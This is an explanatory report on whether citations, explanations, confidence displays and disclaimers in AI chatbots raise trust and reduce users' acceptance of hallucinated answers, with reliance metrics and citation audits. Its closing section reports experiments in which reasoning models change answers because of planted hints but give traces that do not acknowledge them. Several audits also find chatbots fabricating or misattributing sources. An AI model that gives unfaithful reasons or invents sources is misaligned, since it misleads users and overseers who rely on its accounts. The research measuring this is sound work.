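# Do transparency features in AI tools increase user trust and reduce errors from hallucination?

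## What transparency features are and what trust and reliance mean

A transparency feature is anything an AI tool shows beside or within an answer to help the user judge it, such as links to sources, an explanation, a confidence score or a warning. Chatbots built on large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data, now often show several at once. The hope is that people will trust the tools more and be misled less by the tools' mistakes.

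Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot answers that a few days of it is safe as long as he eats first. This is wrong, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The answer comes with links to a hospital leaflet on warfarin, a pharmacy's page on ibuprofen and an article about back pain. It also comes with a fluent paragraph explaining that food protects the stomach lining. The chatbot window has a notice at the bottom, in small grey type, that AI can make mistakes. The man has to decide whether to take the ibuprofen.

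*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used general-purpose chatbots for health information or advice in the past year.

The chatbot's answer is a hallucination, which is a fluent, plausible statement by an AI model that is false or unsupported by any source. OpenAI and Anthropic use the word in much the same way. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* applies it to factually inaccurate responses, including fabricated quotes, studies and citations. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* mentions quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. A model can therefore hallucinate the quotes and citations that a user would look to for reassurance.

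### The families of feature

Sources and citations are the most visible kind of transparency feature. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a user can click a citation to open the page behind it, and a Sources button lists the cited pages together with other relevant links. Google's chatbot Gemini has a similar button and side panel. But according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, the links may include content that is only "related to" parts of the response, and some responses have no links. A link beside a sentence therefore doesn't guarantee that the sentence came from the linked page. OpenAI warns that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and asks users to open the source and check that it supports the answer. Verification means checking an answer against evidence other than the answer itself. Citations don't remove the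 effort this takes, and small design choices can add to it. In August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* reported that in some sessions the Sources button had moved into a three-dot menu, one click further away.

The paragraph about the stomach lining is an explanation. A chatbot's model writes its explanation the same way it writes the answer, so a model that gives a wrong answer can also give a plausible reason for it. In decision-support tools, which recommend decisions such as a diagnosis or a loan approval, "explanation" usually means something more technical. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions, lists feature-based explanations, which show what in the case led to the recommendation, and example-based explanations, which show comparable cases.

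Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the answer. Users often see only a summary of it. Anthropic's developer interface shows a summary of the reasoning of its model Claude, "never the raw chain of thought", and has a setting that omits the summary. OpenAI's developer reference, quoted in a forum thread titled *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, lists concise and detailed summaries as options. Even the full trace may not show how the model produced its answer. Anthropic, writing about its decision to make Claude's thinking visible, admitted that it did not know for certain whether the text truly represents what goes on inside the model.

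Confidence displays use a number, a label, a colour or a phrase to tell the user how sure the tool is, but a display may not measure what it appears to. Gemini had a "double-check" button that highlighted statements in green or orange. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page illustrating a guideline for AI design, describes the colours as a visual expression of uncertainty. According to Google's 2024 help page, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, green meant that Google Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, though the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". Neither colour came from an estimate by the model of its own chance of being right. Google's current help page on sources no longer mentions the button.

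A model can also express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". These verbal hedges partly reflect company policy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary, records that OpenAI's first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. The lack of a hedge is a poor sign that an answer is correct. OpenAI tells users that "Confidence isn't reliability", since a model may sound sure of an incorrect answer.

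Unlike hedges, disclaimers stay the same whatever the answer. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells people not to rely on the chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice and to double-check its responses about other people. The man with the sore back would do well to follow this advice, but the same disclaimer would appear under a correct answer or an incorrect one, so it doesn't help him tell which he has.

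Other transparency features are separate from the answer and explain how the system works. They include help pages, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and model cards, in which developers describe a model and its limits. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in. The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but doesn't record how often they get things right. Users can't reliably fill these gaps by asking the chatbot itself, because Google warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

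### Trust, reliance and satisfaction

Trust is the user's attitude that they can depend on the tool or its answer, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the tool's answer. If the man takes the ibuprofen because of what he read, he has relied on the chatbot, whatever he thinks of chatbots. Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Satisfaction is the user's judgement that the tool was pleasant or useful, and researchers measure it with questionnaire items on usefulness or preference. The man could rate the reply highly for speed and clarity without learning that it was wrong.

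The distinction between trust and reliance is older than chatbots. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed what was known about people working with autopilots, navigation systems and factory controllers. In one of its examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Following earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse, which correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance.

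The research Lee and See reviewed used "trust" inconsistently, to mean an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. To separate these meanings, they used a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which trust "guides, but does not completely determine".

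Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects the choice. People who distrust the automation and feel sure of themselves tend to choose manual control, while people who doubt themselves tend to use the machine. With chatbots, the gap between trust and reliance can be wide. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students called AI bad at mathematics but still used it. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students turned to human experts less often than to AI, even though they trusted the experts more.

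This is one reason why a trust rating does not show whether a user accepted an error. A more basic reason is that the rating contains no information about which answers were correct. Suppose two people each see ten answers, eight of them correct. Both rate their trust at five out of seven and accept eight answers, but one accepts the eight correct answers, while the other accepts six correct answers and both wrong ones. They differ in discrimination, the ability to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring discrimination requires a record of each decision and whether the answer was correct.

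Even with such a record, researchers can count over-reliance in different ways. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision on their own, saw the AI's advice, then decided again. Suppose the man already believed that ibuprofen was fine and the chatbot agreed with him. The traditional count treats this as over-reliance because he followed wrong advice. A newer count, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, excludes his case because the advice did not change his mind. The newer count isolates the AI's influence better, but it requires a first decision, and people often go to a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Zhou and colleagues point out that with health questions, the decision that matters may come even earlier, when people choose whether to ask a chatbot at all.

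Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how likely the tool is to be right. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) uses "undertrust" for the region below, because the harm there is a missed opportunity.) Someone who trusts a chatbot at 80% on every question, when it is right 80% of the time overall, is well calibrated on average but can't tell whether to rely on a particular answer, such as one about warfarin. Lee and See therefore added two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is whether the trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the whole system. Most transparency features that vary from answer to answer are meant to give users' trust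 these two properties.

Trust can also match capability by accident. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes trust, a state of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. This is a demanding standard because trust can have other causes. Lee and See gathered evidence that people's trust in websites responds to photographs, layout and other surface details with no obvious connection to quality, and a neat row of links could affect trust in the same way. Studies seldom test directly for the cause. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions, so a study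 reporting that a feature "calibrated trust" may have measured reliance instead.

### Two claims in one question

A transparency feature can increase trust, reduce errors, do both, or do neither. It increases trust if people who see it trust the tool or its answer more than people who do not. It reduces errors if those who see it adopt fewer wrong answers than those who do not.

| | Fewer wrong answers accepted | No fewer wrong answers accepted |
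|---|---|---|
| **Trust rises** | Users open the links, catch the bad answers and think better of a tool that let them check | The links reassure users who never open them |
| **Trust does not rise** | A warning makes users wary, and they turn down wrong answers, perhaps along with right ones | Users ignore the feature, or grow wary of the tool and act on its answers anyway |

Lee and See's first recommendation to designers was to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". A rise in trust is therefore an improvement only where people had trusted the tool too little, so the top left cell is not always the best outcome. Where people had trusted the tool too much, a feature that works should lower trust ratings. But lower ratings don't prove that a feature works; in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, fuller risk information reduced trust without making people more confident about when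 to rely on a chatbot. A drop in accepted errors is also insufficient evidence, since a user who rejects everything accepts no errors but gets no benefit from the tool.

The claim that transparency features reduce errors is about the mistakes users accept, not how many the model makes. Citations make the two hard to separate, because the web search that supplies the links also changes the answer. OpenAI lists search among the tools that can improve factual accuracy. If people make fewer mistakes with a chatbot that searches the web, the links may have helped them, or the chatbot may have been right more often. To find out which, a researcher has to keep the answer the same and vary only what appears around it.

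Surveys and rating scales provide evidence on whether transparency features increase trust. Testing whether the features reduce errors requires studies in which researchers know which answers are wrong and record what each participant did with them. Nearly all such studies are controlled experiments. Not every experiment on reliance reports both overreliance and underreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis selected because they measured appropriate reliance, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Audits test whether a linked source supports the sentence that cites it, or whether a confidence score matches the real error rate. They involve no users, so they can't settle either claim, but they show how much the features could help a careful user. Logs of real conversations record what people type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that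 they reveal little about private beliefs and later decisions. For example, a log could show that the man asked the chatbot whether it was sure, but not whether he took the ibuprofen.

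## How a feature could change the number of accepted errors

If the answers stay the same, a transparency feature can reduce accepted errors only by changing which answers users accept. It can make users more or less willing to accept answers in general, which moves their acceptance threshold. It can also make wrong answers easier to tell from right ones, which improves discrimination. Some features probably do both.

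### Threshold and discrimination

Let e be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, c the share of right answers that users accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. Out of 1,000 answers, users accept 1000·e·w wrong answers and reject 1000·(1 − e)·(1 − c) right ones.

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and, without any transparency feature, users accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. All figures in this example are invented. A persuasive feature, such as a fluent explanation that nobody checks, makes every answer more convincing. A cautionary feature, such as a warning under every answer, makes them all less convincing. A revealing feature, such as a quoted passage that plainly contradicts a wrong answer, makes only the wrong answers less convincing.

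| | c | w | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers | Right answers rejected per 1,000 answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 0.80 | 0.60 | 30 | 190 | 0.59 |
| Persuasive feature | 0.85 | 0.67 | 33.5 | 142.5 | 0.60 |
| Cautionary feature | 0.70 | 0.47 | 23.5 | 285 | 0.60 |
| Revealing feature | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20 | 190 | 1.09 |

The last column measures discrimination, using signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise. The model assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how credible it is, and that the user accepts any answer that seems more credible than some threshold. Right answers seem more credible on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of the same width, the function z converts the share of answers accepted into the distance of the group's average above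 the threshold, in standard deviations. This distance is z(c) for right answers and z(w) for wrong ones. The difference, d′ = z(c) − z(w), is the distance between the two averages and doesn't depend on the threshold.

Without a feature, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59. The persuasive and cautionary features leave d′ unchanged, except for a difference of 0.01 from rounding the shares, so they only move the threshold. The revealing feature nearly doubles d′.

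The cautionary feature prevents users from accepting 6.5 errors but also leads them to reject 95 right answers, or nearly 15 for each error prevented. The feature is worthwhile only if accepting an error does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. That may well be true for the man on warfarin, who risks a serious bleed if he accepts a wrong answer but may only have to call a pharmacist if he rejects a right one. It isn't true for someone asking when a film came out.

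Under the general rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the best threshold for rejecting an AI's statement depends on the odds that the statement is true and on what the checker gains or loses by each kind of decision. If 5% of answers are wrong and the stakes are equal, a user should reject an answer only if the evidence against it is at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the required ratio falls to one.

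Real users are often poor at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied a signal detection model to ten datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with their own judgement, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong. Those two rates give a discrimination score (d′) of only about 0.4.

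The same analysis shows why caution can be the wrong fix. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by taking more of its advice, even without getting better at spotting its mistakes. In the model, a sceptical threshold helps when the human is more accurate than the AI.

### Measures of reliance

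The simplest measure of overreliance is w, the share of wrong answers that users agree with. Some of this agreement happens by chance, since someone who guesses at random will agree with half of the wrong answers on yes-or-no questions and a quarter on questions with four options. Cautionary and revealing features also both lower w, so you can't tell them apart from w alone.

Some studies report how often users agree with the AI overall or switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis found each of these measures in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed, and they point out that neither accounts for whether the advice was correct. In the worked example, the revealing feature cuts accepted errors by a third, but overall agreement falls only from 79% to 78%.

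More informative measures need the person's own answer from before they saw the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined two:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

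*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), an experiment on warnings and similar features, adapted these measures to large language models (LLMs) and renamed the first one relative LLM reliance. It also changed what counts as self-reliance. If a person and the model choose different wrong options on a multiple-choice question, the person gets credit for self-reliance by keeping their own answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out, so "relative self-reliance" can mean slightly different things in different studies.

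Among cases where the person and the AI disagree, relative LLM reliance corresponds to c, and one minus relative self-reliance corresponds to w. If one reliance measure rises while the other falls, the most likely explanation is that the threshold has moved. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 people classifying images, found the opposite shift. Explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice.

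Either measure can mislead on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 30%. They accepted 28% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice, so they were mostly keeping their first answers. When the AI also highlighted the words its advice was based on, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance barely changed, at 69%. This looks like a small gain in telling right advice from wrong, though the rise in AI reliance was on the edge of statistical significance.

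Bo and colleagues combine the two measures in an appropriate reliance ratio, which is relative LLM reliance divided by (1 − relative self-reliance). A ratio of one means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher ratio is better. However, the ratio can also rise when people only become more cautious. If the shares in the worked example came from cases of disagreement, the ratio would be 1.33 without a feature and 1.49 with the cautionary feature, although d′ is almost the same. A higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong, unless relative LLM reliance has held steady or risen.

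A score that pools right and wrong advice has a similar weakness, because when most of the advice is right, people can raise the score by accepting more advice of both kinds. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

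d′ is less vulnerable to this problem, but it is unstable when there are few wrong answers. Someone who sees two wrong answers and rejects both has a w of zero, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, adds half a case to each count, and it works best with results from several tasks.

For numerical answers, researchers measure the influence of advice with weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). Someone who first guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, gets an estimate of 600 from the AI and settles on 500 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Zero means they ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. The value can be extreme when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which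 gives a weight of −69.3. The formula doesn't include the true number of beans, so researchers have to combine weight of advice with accuracy to assess overreliance.

Nearly all these measures judge a decision by whether the answer turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this can penalise good judgement. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. An unsure person should take the AI's answer, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, this counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI is *expected* to do better than the person.

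Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build expectations into the measurement. They compare each participant with an ideal decision-maker who takes the AI's advice equally often but always in the most promising cases. The participant's shortfall against this ideal is the loss from poor discrimination. Any further shortfall, against an ideal decision-maker who is also free to choose how often to take advice, is the loss from relying too much or too little. Poor discrimination can explain why some studies find that teams of humans and AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests people rely on it too little, even though most of the lost score comes from people accepting its errors. Neither argument makes accepted errors harmless, since the man on warfarin can bleed even if it was reasonable to trust the chatbot.

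### When checking is worth the effort

A feature can help people tell correct answers from wrong ones by helping them check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it without any effort. On this account, a feature reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

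The expected benefit of checking an answer is roughly the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that the check would reveal this, times the loss from acting on the error. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, opening its source would expose 80% of the errors, and acting on an error wastes an hour. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, before subtracting the time spent checking. A sensible user won't spend five minutes searching a long report for that benefit, but should check if the link opens at the relevant sentence and reading it takes 30 seconds.

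Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits was the correct way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50 and laborious to solve by hand.

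The other studies varied the effort and the reward. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more work to follow than a highlighted path, and people who got them accepted more wrong answers. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation along with the AI's answer. They gave up more for highlighting when the maze was harder, and more for highlighting than for written directions.

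Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion from earlier research. They tabulated 29 tests of explanations to see whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This clearly happened in five tests, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. In 21 tests, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not beat its better member. In the remaining three, the team did well with the explanation, but also with only the AI's answer and confidence score. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so when the results were already known, so hindsight could account for some of the pattern.

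Their examples show that highlighted text can make one answer easy to check but not another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted biography, the reader can check the claim quickly. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the phrase "special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the rest, where the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Some checks can also confirm an answer but not refute it. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is invalid, but another route may lead to the same exit. Likewise, a citation that doesn't support a chatbot's claim gives the user a reason to doubt the claim, which may still be true.

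The mazes suited this account unusually well because anyone who traced a wrong path would find the wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations, which real AI systems don't supply. A chatbot can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and then checking the reason takes little effort but doesn't reveal the error.

The account is also difficult to refute. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would reduce overreliance in the medium mazes too, and when it didn't, they suggested that these mazes weren't hard enough. Researchers could explain almost any failed feature this way unless they measure the effort of checking separately. The study of how much pay people would give up was a step towards such a measure, but it found that people valued highlighting more in medium mazes than in small ones, even though highlighting had not clearly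 reduced overreliance in either.

More effort may not help people catch errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, requiring physicians to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight of a malfunctioning AI system. A user without the relevant knowledge can read a source carefully and still miss the error. Fok and Weld accept that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like.

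For chatbots, the most important objection is that a feature can change how likely users think an error is. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of their experiments by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", avoiding giving it human traits and not telling participants how accurate it was. Makers of commercial chatbots don't take these precautions. Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations containing no information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. A row of links might therefore make checking easier while convincing users that they don't need to check. The cost-benefit account can accommodate this, but its prediction becomes uncertain because the feature reduces both the effort of checking and its apparent benefit.

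### Artificial error rates

In many experiments the AI is wrong far more often than the tool it stands for. Schemmer and colleagues had a model that was 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on eight. Bo and colleagues also gave right and wrong advice equally often, and they caution that their results don't measure how people and the model would perform together in practice. Researchers do this because, at a 5% error rate, a participant who saw 16 answers would see fewer than one wrong answer on average, and the researchers would learn very little about w.

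The results can mislead readers who apply them to a more accurate tool. The next table uses the same acceptance rates as the worked example and adds accepted errors to rejected correct answers, counting the two as equally bad.

| | Bad decisions per 1,000, tool wrong 5% of the time | Bad decisions per 1,000, tool wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No feature | 220 | 400 |
| Persuasive feature | 176 | 410 |
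| Cautionary feature | 308.5 | 385 |
| Revealing feature | 210 | 300 |

When half the answers are wrong, the cautionary feature improves decisions and the persuasive one makes them worse. At a 5% error rate, both effects reverse, even though nothing about the users has changed. To find the effect on a real tool, an experimenter would have to measure c and w separately and weight them by the tool's actual error rate.

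Even that correction assumes that c and w would stay the same, and they probably wouldn't, because people tend to miss rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. Combining several people's judgements did not remove the effect. If chatbot users behave the same way, they will accept a larger share of wrong answers from a tool that is seldom wrong than participants accept in an experiment where wrong answers are more common. In the worked example, a rise in w from 0.60 to 0.80 would mean 40 accepted errors per 1,000 instead of 30.

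A higher error rate also increases the incentive to check. The check that is worth 2.4 minutes at a 5% error rate is worth 24 minutes at a 50% error rate. Participants who notice that the AI is often wrong have good reason to open sources they would ignore outside the experiment, so an experiment can make links look more useful than they are. Participants who receive no feedback may not notice, and may keep treating the AI like the tools they already know.

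Discrimination should carry over better than a raw count of errors, because d′ doesn't depend directly on how common errors are. But if a feature raised d′ only because participants checked, the gain could shrink when errors become rare and checking seems less worthwhile. It could also shrink if the tool's real errors are harder to spot than the experimental ones. The AI was simulated in seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and in the maze studies, where the researchers designed every mistake.

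## Whether the sources, reasons and confidence shown are accurate

In the worked example, a quoted passage that contradicts a wrong answer reduces the number of errors users accept. This works only if the passage is real and the link leads to it. Auditors check a tool's links against the web, its stated reasons against the model's behaviour, and its confidence scores against the correct answers.

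### Citations

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, the link leads to the wrong page, or the page doesn't support the claim. Some of these failures are easier for a user to spot than others. The man on warfarin would notice a dead link at once, but if the link opens a real hospital leaflet that says nothing about taking ibuprofen with food, he has to read all of it to find that out.

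Early chatbots often invented sources. In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2024), Aljamaan and Malki asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical topics. Google's Bard produced no references. Of the 500 references from the other five, 34% had hallucinated titles and 62% weren't relevant to the topic.

Tools that search the web made similar mistakes in early 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a Tow Center test of eight such tools. The researchers took passages from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose passages whose original source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with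 error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek attributed 115 of its 200 passages to the wrong source. Grok 3's 200 responses included 154 citations that led to error pages, and it sometimes fabricated links even when it had identified the right article.

This was a harsh test because some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, so the best response was sometimes to decline to answer. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they measured whether a tool could trace a passage to its origin, not whether a source supports what the tool says.

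*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) is a much larger audit that checked only whether the cited pages exist. The audit counted a link as hallucinated if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated by this definition. The highest rates came from a Google "deep research" agent, a tool that runs many searches and writes a long report. It cited an average of 113 links per query. OpenAI's deep research agent also cited many links, but only 3.5% of them were hallucinated.

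Rao and colleagues then asked three newer models experts' questions from 32 fields and collected 168,021 links. The share that didn't open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Newer models have since succeeded all three.

These rates depend heavily on the method. A real page that the archive never stored counts as hallucinated. When Rao and colleagues used a different tool to reclassify links for a fifth of the questions, GPT-5.1's failure rate rose to 16.0% and Claude's fell to 4.9%, reversing their order. Automated audits can also fail entirely. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be matched to any publication. After a reader's question, the researchers traced the citations back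 to the papers' source files and withdrew the result.

Dead links are also the easiest failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool to test links as they wrote, the share of confirmed dead links in the final answers fell below 1%. But the tool can't check whether a page that opens supports the claim it is cited for.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), journalists from 22 organisations read the pages that AI assistants cited. They put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 and rated 2,709 responses. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of responses and significant accuracy problems in 20%. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot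 and Perplexity.

The rate of sourcing problems covers unsupported claims, missing sources and false statements about sources. Much of Gemini's rate came from missing sources and false statements about them. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its responses. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited its account to CBC News and listed five sources, none of them from CBC. The questions may have contributed to this, because each one asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The raters may also have been strict because they were judging how the tools treated their own employers' work.

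Other citations were real but irrelevant. A Perplexity response about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research without supporting the claims.

In 2026, the AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, with 4,326 searches from a benchmark of factual questions. According to Search Engine Land, 85% of the answers were accurate when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% after it switched to Gemini 3. However, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that over the same period, the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose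 from 37% to 56%.

As a result, finding that the links don't fully support an answer is now weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose that every wrong answer lacked full support, which is the best case for a user who checks. Out of 1,000 answers from the Gemini 3 version, 90 wrong ones and about 510 right ones would then lack full support. When a user opened the links and found that they didn't fully support the answer, it would still be right 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the Gemini 2 version. A user who rejected all such answers from the Gemini 3 version would reject more than half of its right answers.

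*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports a lower figure from another study, which found that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support. The two results may be compatible, because this figure is a share of claims and the earlier one is a share of whole answers. If each claim independently has a one in nine chance of being unsupported, an answer with seven claims has a 1 − (8/9)⁷ = 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

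### Explanations and reasoning traces

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Researchers can't see this from the text alone, so they plant a cause and look for a mention of it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong option, for example a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
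3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the answer.
4. Another model judges whether the reasoning trace acknowledges that the answer depends on the hint.

Of 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, 69.7% had traces that acknowledged the hint. This share, the faithfulness rate, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models. Traces acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 54% of those attributed to a professor and 36% of those based on the model supposedly having chosen the same option before.

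The last two kinds of hint resemble things that users say. If the man on warfarin mentions that his brother, a nurse, thinks ibuprofen is fine, the chatbot might agree because of the brother's opinion but give the stomach lining as its reason.

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75% of the time. Young cites an older study, by Chen and colleagues (2025), that found lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference doesn't show that models have improved. Young's rate was probably higher in part because the hints were blunter and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

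The measured acknowledgment rate depends heavily on the judging method. Young also scored the same answers with a keyword search, using a panel of three models for unclear cases, and the overall rate rose to 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor, it rose from 54% to 97%. The keyword search counts any trace that mentions the professor's opinion, even if the trace goes on to present the answer as the model's own conclusion. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, although both methods found that every model left some hints unacknowledged.

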